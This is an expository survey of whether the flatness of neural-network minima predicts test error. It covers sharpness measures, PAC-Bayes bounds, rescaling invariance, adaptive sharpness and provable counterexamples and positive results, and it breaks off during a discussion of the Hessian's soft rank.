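# Sharpness of Minima and Generalization: Why Flatness Measures Often Fail to Track Test Error, and the Role of the Learning Rate

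## What sharpness is, and why flat minima were expected to generalize

The sharpness of a trained neural network is how quickly its training loss rises when its weights move slightly from where training ended. A network whose loss barely changes is at a flat minimum, and a network whose loss climbs steeply is at a sharp minimum. The flat-minima hypothesis is that networks at flat minima do better on new data. *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) gave the idea its classic form, and *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) revived it with experiments on batch size. It has since inspired new training methods and a good deal of criticism. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) still describes the link between flatness and generalization as a subtle, widely discussed heuristic.

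### Training, testing and curvature

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which we can collect in a vector w. For each training example, a loss function measures the mismatch between the network's output and the right answer. The training loss L(w) is the average of these losses over the training set. Test error is the share of mistakes on examples not used in training, and the generalization gap is the difference between test and training performance. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues, 2018) defines the gap theoretically as the difference between the training loss and the expected loss over the distribution that produced the data. That distribution is unknown, so in practice we estimate the expected loss on a test set.

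A network can have a larger generalization gap than another and still have lower test error. For example, a network with 10% training error and 15% test error has a gap of 5 points, while one with no training error and 8% test error has a gap of 8 points but is the better classifier.

Training usually proceeds by gradient descent. At each update the weights take a step against the gradient, the vector of slopes of the loss:

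w ← w − η∇L(w)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient from all the training data, while stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random sample. The batch size is the number of examples in that sample, typically between 32 and 512, and smaller batches give noisier steps.

Modern networks usually have far more weights than training examples, and many settings of the weights reach nearly the same training loss but can differ considerably in test error. Training loss alone therefore cannot identify the settings with low test error, so researchers turned to the shape of the loss around each solution.

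The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, describes the shape of the loss around a minimum. Because H is symmetric, it has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue gives the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector. At a minimum, no eigenvalue is negative. The loss rises steeply along directions with large eigenvalues and stays nearly flat along directions with eigenvalues near zero. Huang and Deng report that trained networks consistently have a few large eigenvalues, well separated from a broad group near zero.

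### The argument from precision

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. They argued for such regions using the minimum description length principle, which holds that the model that takes the fewest bits to describe should generalize best.

Suppose a sender wants to transmit a trained network to a receiver who knows the inputs but not the right answers. At a sharp minimum the sender must give each weight to many digits, since a small mistake ruins the fit. At a flat minimum rough values will do. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber made this exact by drawing a box around the solution. The box extends a distance Δᵢ on either side of weight i, and the Δᵢ are as large as they can be while the network's outputs on the training inputs stay within a small tolerance. To encode a weight, the sender takes the interval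 of allowed values and halves it repeatedly, writing down a 0 or a 1 for each half chosen, until what remains fits inside the box. In their experiments weights ranged from −30 to 30. A weight that may be off by 1 then costs at most 6 bits, while a weight that may be off by only 0.01 can cost 13. Over the whole network the cost is

bits = Σᵢ −log Δᵢ + constant

so the largest box gives the shortest description. There is a Bayesian version too: a flat minimum is a "fat" peak of the probability distribution over weights, one with a lot of probability mass under it.

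The last step, from short description to good generalization, is a principle rather than a theorem, as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber acknowledged. They noted that if every possible target function were equally likely, no method could be expected to beat one that simply reduces training error, so their argument assumes that simple solutions are more likely to be right. Their earlier conference paper, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, also assumed that minima of the training error lie close to weights that suit the full data, and that those good weights need not be known exactly. The second assumption comes close to assuming that good solutions are flat. The number of bits needed for the weights can also differ from the complexity of the function they compute. Rescaling later undermined the argument because it changes the weights without changing the function.

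Flat minimum search turns the argument into an algorithm by adding the description length to the training error and minimizing the sum. On a noisy two-class problem with 200 training points, where no classifier can get below 9.27% error, ten ordinary networks ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that floor. Ten networks trained with flat minimum search from the same starting weights ended 0.00 to 0.25 points above it. The method also had the best average score on all three tasks of predicting the German stock index, though the margin ranged from very small (43.62 against 43.49 for weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights) to large (21.26 against 12.97). The networks had only eight or nine hidden units, and one of the stock-market training sets held 24 data points. Flat minimum search also switched off units and weights during training, so we can't tell from these results how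 much of the benefit came from flatness and how much from a smaller network.

In their 1997 paper, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber considered running ordinary training from several starting points and keeping the flattest result, but they rejected the plan because they believed ordinary gradient descent moves away from flat regions. By contrast, in the modern form of the hypothesis, small-batch SGD finds flat minima on its own.

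### The shifted-loss picture

Most people now learn the hypothesis from a drawing, the best-known version of which is a "conceptual sketch" by Keskar and colleagues. It shows a training loss curve with one wide valley and one narrow valley, and a test loss curve of the same shape shifted slightly sideways. The shift hardly changes the loss at the bottom of the wide valley, but the bottom of the narrow valley ends up under a steep part of the test curve, where the test loss is much higher than the training loss.

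Suppose the training loss near a minimum is λx²/2, where λ is the curvature, and the test loss is the same curve shifted by s. At x = 0 the training loss is zero and the test loss is λs²/2. With s = 0.1, a curvature of 2 gives a test loss of 0.01 and a curvature of 200 gives a test loss of 1. With many weights, the shift is a vector s and the test loss at the training minimum is sᵀHs/2, where H is the Hessian of the training loss.

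The shifted-loss picture of why flat minima generalize assumes that the test loss is the training loss shifted in weight space, by about the same distance at sharp minima as at flat ones. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, object that nothing justifies the shift. They offer an alternative in which the test loss is the training loss plus a random perturbation. The gap between test and training loss at a minimum is then the perturbation's value there, whatever the curvature, so a flat minimum can easily have a larger gap than a sharp one.

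Neither drawing is evidence about real networks. The shift is exact in one familiar case, least-squares regression with a linear model, when the test set reuses the training inputs with fresh noise in the targets. The test loss is then the training loss moved sideways, plus a constant. But the Hessian of a linear model's squared loss is the same everywhere, so all its minima are equally sharp and this case can't show whether flatter minima generalize better. Even if the picture holds for deep networks, the expression sᵀHs/2 depends on the direction of the shift. A shift along a flat direction adds nothing to the loss, however steep the walls are elsewhere. For a shift of a given length, the largest eigenvalue of H determines the increase in the worst direction, and the sum of the eigenvalues determines the average increase over random directions.

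### Measuring sharpness

Sharpness measures in the literature differ in whether they use the worst direction or the average one. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that flatness had slightly different meanings in different works, and it still does. The table gives the standard measures, where δ is a perturbation of the weights, ρ (the radius) sets its size, and L_S is the loss on a subset S of the training data.

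| Measure | Definition | Value at a minimum, for small ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue, λmax | curvature in the steepest direction | (does not use ρ) |
| Hessian trace, tr(H) | sum of the curvatures over all directions | (does not use ρ) |
| Worst-case sharpness | maximum of L(w + δ) − L(w) over all δ of length at most ρ | ρ²λmax/2 |
| Average-case sharpness | mean of L(w + δ) − L(w) when each entry of δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ | ρ² tr(H)/2 |
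| m-sharpness | worst-case sharpness of L_S, averaged over subsets S of m training examples | mean of ρ²λmax(H_S)/2, if w minimizes every L_S |

The last column follows from a Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss near w by its slope and curvature:

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + ∇L(w)ᵀδ + δᵀHδ/2

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so a small perturbation δ raises the loss by about δᵀHδ/2. Among all δ of length ρ, δᵀHδ is largest along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, λmax, where it equals ρ²λmax. The worst-case rise is therefore about ρ²λmax/2. To find the average rise, we expand δᵀHδ as a sum of terms Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ. The noise in different weights is independent, so the terms with i ≠ j average to zero. Each term with i = j averages to ρ²Hᵢᵢ, and these add up to ρ² tr(H), so the average rise is about ρ² tr(H)/2.

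Worst-case sharpness measures curvature only if the weights are at a minimum. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) points out that away from a minimum, the slope dominates the worst-case rise in loss, which becomes roughly ρ times the length of the gradient. The average-case rise avoids this problem because uphill and downhill moves cancel. Many large networks stop training well short of zero loss, so their worst-case sharpness may reflect slope more than curvature.

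The other is that ρ means different things in the two measures. Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ in each of d weights has a typical length of ρ√d, or 1,000ρ for a million weights. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, instead fix the length of the random perturbation at ρ, which makes the average rise in loss smaller by a factor of d. Keskar and colleagues used another variant, the largest rise in loss within a box whose sides grow with the size of the weights, reported as a percentage of one plus the loss. Because of these differences, numbers from different papers are seldom comparable.

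The worst case is also hard to compute because it requires searching all directions. In practice, researchers run a few steps of an optimizer and use the highest loss they reach, which is a lower bound on the true maximum.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced the fifth measure, m-sharpness. The paper's training method, SAM, lowers the loss at a nearby worse point instead of at the current weights. When SAM ran on several processors, each processor found the worst direction for its own m examples. m-sharpness is the average of the resulting increases in loss. It is at least as large as ordinary worst-case sharpness, because a separate direction for each subset can raise the loss more than one shared direction. For example, suppose two training examples have losses x² and y², and the weights are at the minimum,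 x = y = 0. The average loss, (x² + y²)/2, can rise by at most ρ²/2 within radius ρ. Each loss can rise by ρ² on its own, so sharpness is twice as large with m = 1.

In that example the value for m = 1, ρ², also equals the average-case value ρ² tr(H)/2, because the trace is 2. The two values agree whenever a network with a single output fits every example exactly under squared loss. Each example's own Hessian then has at most one nonzero eigenvalue, so its largest eigenvalue is its trace, and the average over examples is the trace of H. Changing m therefore moves the measure between λmax and the trace. Wen and colleagues proved a matching result about SAM for small learning rates and radii. Full-batch SAM moves toward the minimum with the smallest λmax, while SAM with one example at a time moves toward the minimum with the smallest trace.

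### A network with two weights

Consider a network with one input and two weights in a row, a and b, so that its output is ab times the input. Give it one training example, with input 1 and right answer 1. Under squared loss

L(a, b) = (ab − 1)²/2

Every pair with ab = 1 fits the example exactly, so the minima form a curve. The Hessian has diagonal entries b² and a², and its off-diagonal entries are both 2ab − 1, which equals 1 at a minimum. The determinant there is a²b² − 1 = 0 and the trace is a² + b², so the eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b².

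The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve, where the network still fits, and the other eigenvalue to the direction perpendicular to it. On the curve, λmax reaches its smallest value, 2, only at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The other minima are sharper even though they give the same output, which is the simplest example of the rescaling problem.

The approximations can be checked at (1, 1) with ρ = 0.1. Moving a distance 0.1 across the curve changes both weights to about 1.071 and raises the loss to 0.0107, close to the predicted ρ²λmax/2 = 0.0100. Moving the same distance along the level direction changes the weights to about 1.071 and 0.929 and raises the loss to only about 0.00001. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 in each weight raises the loss by 0.01005 on average, close to the predicted ρ² tr(H)/2 = 0.0100. Gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) only if η is below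 1, because λmax is 2 there and must stay below 2/η.

Here λmax and the trace agree because only one eigenvalue is nonzero. With more weights, they can disagree about which minimum is flatter. Andriushchenko and colleagues study a model made of many such pairs (u, v), in which λmax at a minimum is the largest value of u² + v² over the pairs and the trace is the sum of those values. Suppose one solution has two pairs with values 2 and 2, and another has values 3 and 0. The first is flatter by λmax (2 against 3), but the second is flatter by the trace (3 against 4). A claim that flat minima generalize better therefore needs to specify how flatness is measured.

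### Two hypotheses and a rank correlation

The claim that flat minima generalize better is incomplete unless it specifies how sharpness relates to test error. Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak hypothesis. Under the strong hypothesis, sharpness and test error are highly correlated, so sharpness ranks models by test error, which would suggest a causal link. Under the weak hypothesis, the flattest models generalize well, but sharp models may do well or badly. A sharp network with excellent test error is therefore evidence against only the strong hypothesis, while a very flat network with poor test error is evidence against both.

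The usual statistic for the strong version is Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. Each pair of models gets a score of +1 if the model with higher sharpness also has higher test error, and −1 if the order is reversed. τ is the average score over all pairs. It is 1 when the two orderings agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), by Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, used τ to judge how well various quantities predict the generalization gap.

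Suppose three networks have these values:

| Model | Sharpness | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5% |
| B | 20 | 7% |
| C | 40 | 6% |

Sharpness and test error rank A and B in the same order, and also A and C. They rank B and C in opposite orders, since C is sharper but has the lower error. The scores are +1, +1 and −1, so τ = 1/3. In general, sharpness orders a share (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs correctly, which here is two out of three. A τ of 0.3 over a large collection therefore means that sharpness orders about 65% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for coin flips. The flattest model, A, is also the best one, so these three networks fit the weak hypothesis, while the strong one already looks doubtful. A modest τ does not by itself refute the weak hypothesis, which has to be checked by looking at the flattest models separately.

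The value of τ depends on which models are compared. Andriushchenko and colleagues compare only networks with the same architecture and measure sharpness on the same training points, because changing either gives a different loss surface and the geometric argument concerns a single surface. They correlate sharpness with test error, whereas Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues used the generalization gap, and these can rank two networks in opposite orders when their training errors differ. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes how a measure can have a high τ over a mixed collection of networks even if it ranks them correctly when only the learning rate varies and no better than chance when only the batch size varies.

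## What can be proved about flatness and test error

The main theorems in favor of flat minima are PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which put an upper limit on the average test loss of a network with random noise in its weights. This limit tends to be lower for flat minima because the noise raises their training loss less.

### A PAC-Bayes bound, term by term

Before seeing any data, we choose a probability distribution P over weights, the prior. After training we choose another distribution Q, the posterior, which may depend on the training data in any way. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − ε over the draw of n training examples

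E_Q[test loss] ≤ E_Q[training loss] + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/ε)) / (2(n − 1)) ]

E_Q is the average over weights drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P. It is zero when Q and P are identical and large when Q concentrates on weights that are unlikely under P.

Flatness comes in through the choice of distributions. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) takes P to be Gaussian noise around zero and Q to be Gaussian noise around the trained weights w, with the same standard deviation ρ for every weight. The divergence is then ‖w‖²/(2ρ²), where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, and the bound becomes

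E[L_test(w + δ)] ≤ L(w) + (E[L(w + δ)] − L(w)) + √[ (‖w‖²/(2ρ²) + ln(n/ε)) / (2(n − 1)) ]

The difference in brackets is the average-case sharpness, which is about ρ² tr(H)/2 at a minimum of the loss. The square root is a complexity term that accounts for having chosen w from all possible weights. Increasing ρ lowers the complexity term but raises the sharpness term. The sharpness term grows more slowly for a flat network, so the bound can use a larger ρ.

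If we ignore the logarithm and choose the ρ that minimizes the sum of the sharpness and complexity terms, that sum is about 3(tr(H)‖w‖²/(32n))^(1/3). With 50,000 examples and ‖w‖ = 10, it is 0.26 when tr(H) is 10. When tr(H) is 1,000, it is 1.19, which makes the bound useless because the loss cannot exceed 1.

We have to fix the prior in advance, so strictly we may not tune ρ to the trained network. Foret and colleagues get around this by proving the bound for a list of prior widths at once and dividing the allowed failure probability among them, which adds little to the logarithm. The bound also limits only the test loss of the noisy network, while we use the network without noise. Foret and colleagues therefore assume that noise does not lower the test loss, which they expect to hold at the end of training but not for arbitrary weights.

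A valid bound may still rank networks wrongly. Two networks with bounds of 0.3 and 0.5 can have test losses of 0.2 and 0.1. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite as an example the VC dimension, a classical measure of how rich a class of functions is. A larger VC dimension raises the bound, yet in experiments networks with a larger VC dimension typically generalize better.

Sharpness is also only one part of the bound. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) argues that sharpness needs to be balanced with another measure, such as the norm of the weights, and the formula above depends on the product tr(H)‖w‖². In the two-weight network from the previous section, with output ab times the input, the trace and the squared norm are both a² + b² at a minimum. Their product is 4 at (1, 1) and about 10,002 at (10, 0.1), so the bound is much worse at the second setting, although both compute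 the same function and have the same test loss.

Better bounds of the same type would not remove the problem in general. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) studied estimates of test loss that use only the training set and the trained model. They proved that if a class of models has VC dimension d and the training set has at most d/2 examples, any such estimate is off by roughly 1/8 or more for at least 49% of the combinations of learning algorithm and data distribution. They say the result applies to sharpness-based PAC-Bayes bounds, but acknowledge that others interpret it differently. The theorem does not rule out a bound that is tight for one training method on one kind of data.

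### Rescaling a good network until it is sharp

The example with (10, 0.1) is a case of a general construction by Dinh and colleagues. It applies to networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(z, 0) for an input z. Multiplying z by a positive number α also multiplies the output by α. We can therefore multiply all the weights going into a hidden layer by α and divide all the weights coming out of it by α without changing the function the network computes, so the training loss and test error stay the same.

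The curvature changes, however. Let D be the diagonal matrix with 1/α for each first-layer weight and α for each second-layer weight. The Hessian at the new weights is DHD. Curvature γ in a first-layer weight becomes γ/α², which grows without limit as α approaches zero. The curvature in a second-layer weight grows as α rises. Dinh and colleagues conclude that every minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent minimum with λmax as large as we like.

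In the two-weight network, setting α = 10 moves the weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1). The diagonal entries of the Hessian change from 1 and 1 to 0.01 and 100, the off-diagonal entries stay at 1, and λmax rises from 2 to 100.01.

Other definitions of sharpness have the same weakness:

- **Worst-case sharpness.** We can shrink the first layer until its length is ρ. A perturbation of length ρ can then set it to zero, which leaves a network with constant output. At (0.1, 10) with ρ = 0.1, the perturbation reaches (0, 10), where the loss is 0.5.
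- **Volume of the flat region.** This was Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's notion of flatness. In the two-weight network, the loss stays below s²/2 wherever ab lies between 1 − s and 1 + s. That strip follows the curve ab = 1 out to infinity and has infinite area for every s > 0. Dinh and colleagues prove the same for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, so by this measure all minima are equally flat.
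- **Many eigenvalues at once.** In deeper networks, rescaling several layers can raise a large number of eigenvalues together, so it doesn't help to ignore a few large ones.

We can also change the coordinates. If we record a weight in thousandths, the recorded number is a thousand times larger and the curvature along it is a million times smaller, but the network computes the same function. Some coordinate changes are standard practice, such as weight normalization, which stores a weight vector as a length and a direction vector. The stored direction vector can have any length, and Dinh and colleagues show that every minimum then has equivalents that are arbitrarily sharp and equivalents that are arbitrarily flat.

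Rescaling disproves the claim that sharp minima must generalize badly, and with it the strong hypothesis as a statement about all minima. It is much weaker evidence against the weak hypothesis, that the flattest minima generalize well. In the two-weight network, rescaling can't bring λmax below 2. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (Qiao and Wang, 2025) also notes that rescaling can sharpen a minimum without limit but can flatten it only until the layers are balanced. Training may also never reach the unbalanced minima. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 can settle at (1, 1), but it would need a learning rate below 0.02 to settle at (10, 0.1).

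### Measures that rescaling leaves alone

Adaptive sharpness corrects the definition of sharpness by scaling each perturbation to the size of its weight. The worst-case version is the largest value of L(w + δ) − L(w) over all δ for which the vector with entries δᵢ/|wᵢ| has length at most ρ. A weight of 10 can move ten times as far as a weight of 1. The average-case version averages the same difference over Gaussian noise δ with standard deviation ρ|wᵢ| for weight i.

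Andriushchenko and colleagues show that multiplying each weight wᵢ by a positive factor cᵢ does not change adaptive sharpness if the rescaling leaves the network's function unchanged for all values of the weights.

1. At the rescaled weights, we may use any δ for which the vector with entries δᵢ/(cᵢ|wᵢ|) has length at most ρ.
2. Write δᵢ = cᵢδ′ᵢ. The factors cᵢ cancel, and the condition on δ′ is the one that applied at the original weights.
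3. The perturbed weights are cᵢwᵢ + cᵢδ′ᵢ = cᵢ(wᵢ + δ′ᵢ). This is the rescaled copy of w + δ′, so its loss is L(w + δ′).
4. Both searches therefore run over the same losses and find the same maximum.

For small ρ at a minimum, worst-case adaptive sharpness is ρ²/2 times the largest eigenvalue of a rescaled Hessian with entries Hᵢⱼ|wᵢ||wⱼ|. In the two-weight network, all four entries are 1 at (1, 1). They are also all 1 at (10, 0.1), where they are 0.01 × 10², 1 × 10 × 0.1 (twice) and 100 × 0.1². So the largest eigenvalue is 2 at both points.

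Several other measures stay the same under rescaling. Relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues proposed in 2021, combines the curvature of a single layer with the size of that layer's weights. Despite the name, a high value means a sharp minimum. The square of the Fisher–Rao norm, from Liang and colleagues in 2019, is wᵀFw, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the network's predictions respond to small changes in the weights. A third measure is the smallest trace among all rescaled copies of a network. The table gives the values for the two-weight network.

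| Measure | Formula in the two-weight network | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | a² + b² | 2 | 100.01 |
| Largest eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian | 2(ab)² | 2 | 2 |
| Relative flatness of the first layer | a² × b² | 1 | 1 |
| Squared Fisher–Rao norm | 4(ab)² | 4 | 4 |
| Smallest trace among rescaled copies | 2ab | 2 | 2 |

Other transformations besides rescaling can change the weights without changing the function. The attention scores of a transformer depend on a product of two weight matrices, so we can multiply one matrix by any invertible matrix and the other by the matching inverse, and the scores stay the same. Adaptive sharpness can change under this transformation because it treats each weight separately. For example, take a network with output u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ and target 1. With u = v = (1, 0), the largest eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian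 is 2. If we rotate both vectors by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71), the output is still 1 but the eigenvalue falls to 1.

Newer work therefore tries to remove whole families of symmetries. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) treats all weight settings related by a symmetry as a single point, measures flatness on the resulting quotient space, and proves links between this flatness and generalization. According to *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026), recent research holds that transformers need constructions of this kind. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) instead measures distance with the Fisher matrix and connects flatness in that geometry to a PAC-Bayes bound. *Monge SAM* (Jacobsen and Arvanitidis, 2025) is a version of SAM that uses a distance derived from the loss surface.

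*Rényi Sharpness* (Zhang, Sun and Liu, 2026) divides the Hessian eigenvalues of a layer by their sum. Rescaling a layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same number, so these shares do not change. Rényi sharpness is the negative entropy of the shares, which is high when a few directions hold most of the curvature. The paper gives two generalization bounds. However, the measure depends on how uneven the curvature is but not on its size, so a layer with eigenvalues 100 and 100 gets the same score as one with eigenvalues 1 and 1. The analysis also assumes that the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues, although it usually has many when a network has many more weights than examples.

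An easier-to-compute substitute for an invariant measure may not be invariant itself. In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo (2026) examined an upper bound on relative flatness that other researchers had used to certify and train networks. The bound is the product of the squared size of the last layer's weight matrix, the squared size of its input features, and a term for the network's uncertainty. The last layer has one row of weights per class, and adding the same vector to every row changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the exact relative flatness, but it can make the upper bound grow without limit. For example, with two classes, one feature and rows 1 and −1, the squared size of the weight matrix is 2, and adding 10 to both rows raises it to 202. Opazo fixes this by subtracting the average row before computing the bound.

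Invariance alone does not determine one correct measure. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, note that any way of measuring distance between weight settings gives an invariant curvature, provided we transform the distance along with the weights. The suitable distance depends on the purpose. For recovering a model's true weights, sharp minima would be preferable, because a sharply curved loss determines the weights more precisely.

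### Confidence lowers sharpness

Classifiers are usually trained with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the right class. Once a classifier gets every training example right, we can reduce this loss further by multiplying its last layer by a large number. The predicted classes stay the same, but the probabilities move toward 0 and 1. Unlike the rescalings above, this changes the network's outputs, so it can also change adaptive sharpness.

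A classifier with one weight w and one training example with input 1 has the two-class cross-entropy (logistic) loss ln(1 + e^(−w)). For small ρ, its average-case adaptive sharpness is ρ²/2 times w² times the curvature of the loss. At w = 2 the curvature is 0.105, so w² × curvature is 0.42. At w = 10 the curvature is 0.000045, so the product is 0.0045. Increasing w from 2 to 10 therefore makes the classifier about 90 times flatter by this measure without changing any of its decisions.

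Andriushchenko and colleagues handle this with logit normalization, a method from Tsuzuku and colleagues. For each input, it divides the logits, which are the network's raw class scores before conversion to probabilities, by their standard deviation across classes. Logits of 3, 1 and −1 have a standard deviation of 1.63 and become 1.84, 0.61 and −0.61. Logits of 30, 10 and −10 give the same result. The drawback is that training minimized a different loss, so the trained weights may not be at a minimum of the normalized one. In that case, worst-case sharpness reflects slope as well as curvature.

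Qiao and Wang proved that confident predictions can make the loss flat even when the labels are random. They place n training inputs at equal distances between −1 and 1 and give them any labels. They construct a two-layer ReLU network that fits every label with an output of +γ or −γ, for any γ. Its largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most a constant times (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ). This bound approaches zero as γ grows because the slope and curvature of the logistic loss both fall like e^(−γ), while the network's derivatives grow only polynomially. With 100 examples, the expression is about 4.5 at γ = 10 and 0.0004 at γ = 20.

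If some labels are wrong, this network fits them with high confidence and will do badly on new data, yet it can be made arbitrarily flat. The weak hypothesis therefore fails here, which rescaling alone could not show. The result depends on the loss function. Under squared loss, in the same one-dimensional setting, networks that fit noisy labels exactly must be sharp.

The construction shows that such networks exist but doesn't show that training finds them. In Qiao and Wang's experiments, gradient descent with a constant learning rate did not reach these solutions, particularly when there were many training examples. They also prove that flatness limits how much the slope of the learned function can vary over the part of the input range where the network's predictions remain uncertain. If the outputs stay bounded, the weights do not grow too quickly with the number of training examples n,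 and training fits the data well, the excess test loss in this region shrinks at close to the best possible rate, n^(−2/5). These results all concern networks with a single input variable.

### The right measure depends on the data

Once the problems of scale are dealt with, we still have to choose between average-case and worst-case sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues study this choice in diagonal linear networks, the many-pair models from the previous section. The prediction is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its coefficient βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. The task is regression with far more coefficients than examples, so many solutions fit the training data exactly.

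Suppose the input variables are uncorrelated and have equal scale. At a minimum, each pair then has the curvatures of the two-weight network, vᵢ² for uᵢ and uᵢ² for vᵢ. Now scale the noise so that uᵢ receives variance ρ²|uᵢ|/|vᵢ| and vᵢ receives variance ρ²|vᵢ|/|uᵢ|. Each of the two weights adds ρ²|uᵢvᵢ|/2 to the average rise in loss. The total is

average-case adaptive sharpness = ρ² Σᵢ |βᵢ|

while the same scaling in the worst case gives

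worst-case adaptive sharpness = ρ² maxᵢ |βᵢ|

Neither expression changes under rescaling, but they can favor opposite solutions. The coefficients (3, 0, 0, 0) have a smaller sum than (1, 1, 1, 1), 3 versus 4, so they are flatter on average, but their largest value is 3 rather than 1, so they are sharper in the worst case. A small sum suggests low test error when only a few inputs matter, while a small maximum is the better guide when all inputs matter about equally. We can't determine from the curvature alone which kind of data we have.

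Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on 200 diagonal networks with 200 coefficients each, 90% of which had a true value of zero. They trained the networks with different learning rates and starting points until the training loss reached 0.00001. The average-case formula is only approximate here, because it assumes uncorrelated inputs, which would leave just one solution, but it matched the sum of absolute coefficients well. The adaptive trace ranked the networks by test loss better than the ordinary trace, with a τ of about 0.8, so it ordered about 90% of pairs correctly. The adaptive largest eigenvalue could move in the opposite direction to the adaptive trace, even though the model was simple enough for the researchers to know in advance which quantity governs generalization.

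### Flat minima that generalize badly

Flatness can fail to track test error even without the complicated loss surfaces of neural networks. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026) constructs such a failure in stochastic convex optimization, where each example's loss is a smooth, bowl-shaped function of the weights and ordinary gradient descent generalizes optimally. Under the paper's strict definition, a minimum is flat only if the training loss is exactly zero everywhere within a distance ρ of it.

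The construction goes as follows. Each example is a random string of zeros and ones with 2ⁿ positions, where n is the number of training examples. There is one weight per position and one extra weight. The loss of an example is

½ max(r − ρ, 0)²

where r is the length of the weight vector after we drop every weight whose position holds a 0 in the example. The extra weight always counts.

Any given position is 0 in all n training examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ positions, so the chance that at least one of them is 0 in every training example is about 63%. If I is such a position, setting its weight to 1 and all the others to 0 makes r equal to 0 on the training set. A perturbation of length ρ can't raise r above ρ there, so this is a perfectly flat minimum. A new example has a 1 at position I half of the time, and the loss is then (1 − ρ)²/2. For ρ up to 1/2, the average test loss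 is therefore at least 1/16, however many training examples there are.

When the extra weight is ρ and all the others are 0, the loss is zero on every possible example, so this solution generalizes perfectly. But any increase in the extra weight immediately raises the loss, which makes the minimum sharp. Schliserman and colleagues also show that training methods that look for flat minima can reach bad solutions in settings of this kind.

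The number of weights in the counterexample is exponential in the number of training examples, so 30 examples already require about a billion weights. The same problem also has flat minima that generalize perfectly, such as the one with all weights at zero, and it is unknown whether a problem can exist in which every flat minimum is bad. The counterexample disproves the claim that flat minima always generalize, but it doesn't establish how often a flat minimum of a real network generalizes badly.

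### Settings where flatness provably helps

In *Flatness and Generalization*, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) prove a positive result by considering only the flattest solutions and using more natural data. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels depend on a few directions of the input (a multi-index model). The network has two layers, at least as many hidden units as training examples, and activations such as ReLU that allow weights to be rescaled between layers without changing the output. They compare only networks that fit the training data exactly, and they measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian.

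To deal with rescaling, we can take the smallest trace among all rescaled copies of a network. For ReLU units this is about √d Σⱼ|aⱼ|, where d is the input dimension and aⱼ is the output weight of hidden unit j once we scale its input weights to length 1. As in the diagonal network, removing the rescaling symmetry turns the trace into a sum of absolute coefficients.

Vardhan and colleagues then prove two results. First, networks that fit the training data with hidden units pointing away from the directions that matter have a large test loss, and for ReLU their trace is at least about √n times the smallest possible one, even after the best rescaling. With 10,000 training examples, that is a factor of about 100. Dinh and colleagues' rescaling can make a good network arbitrarily sharp, but it cannot make these networks as flat as the flattest. Second, under stronger conditions, every network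 whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum has a test loss that shrinks toward the best possible as n grows.

The stronger conditions require that a small network of the same type reproduce the true function almost exactly and that the labels be nearly free of noise. With 1,000 examples and 2,000 hidden units, the label noise must stay below roughly 0.0007, for labels of order 1. The theorem also gives no ranking of networks that are only moderately flat. Vardhan and colleagues explain that the convex counterexample does not contradict their result because it needs an input coordinate that is zero in every training example, which Gaussian inputs practically never produce.

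Shoham and colleagues defend flatness by measuring it differently. They assume training with weight decay, which adds a penalty λ‖w‖²/2 to the loss, and define the soft rank of the Hessian as

rank_λ(H) = tr(H(H + λI)⁻¹) = Σᵢ hᵢ/(hᵢ + λ)

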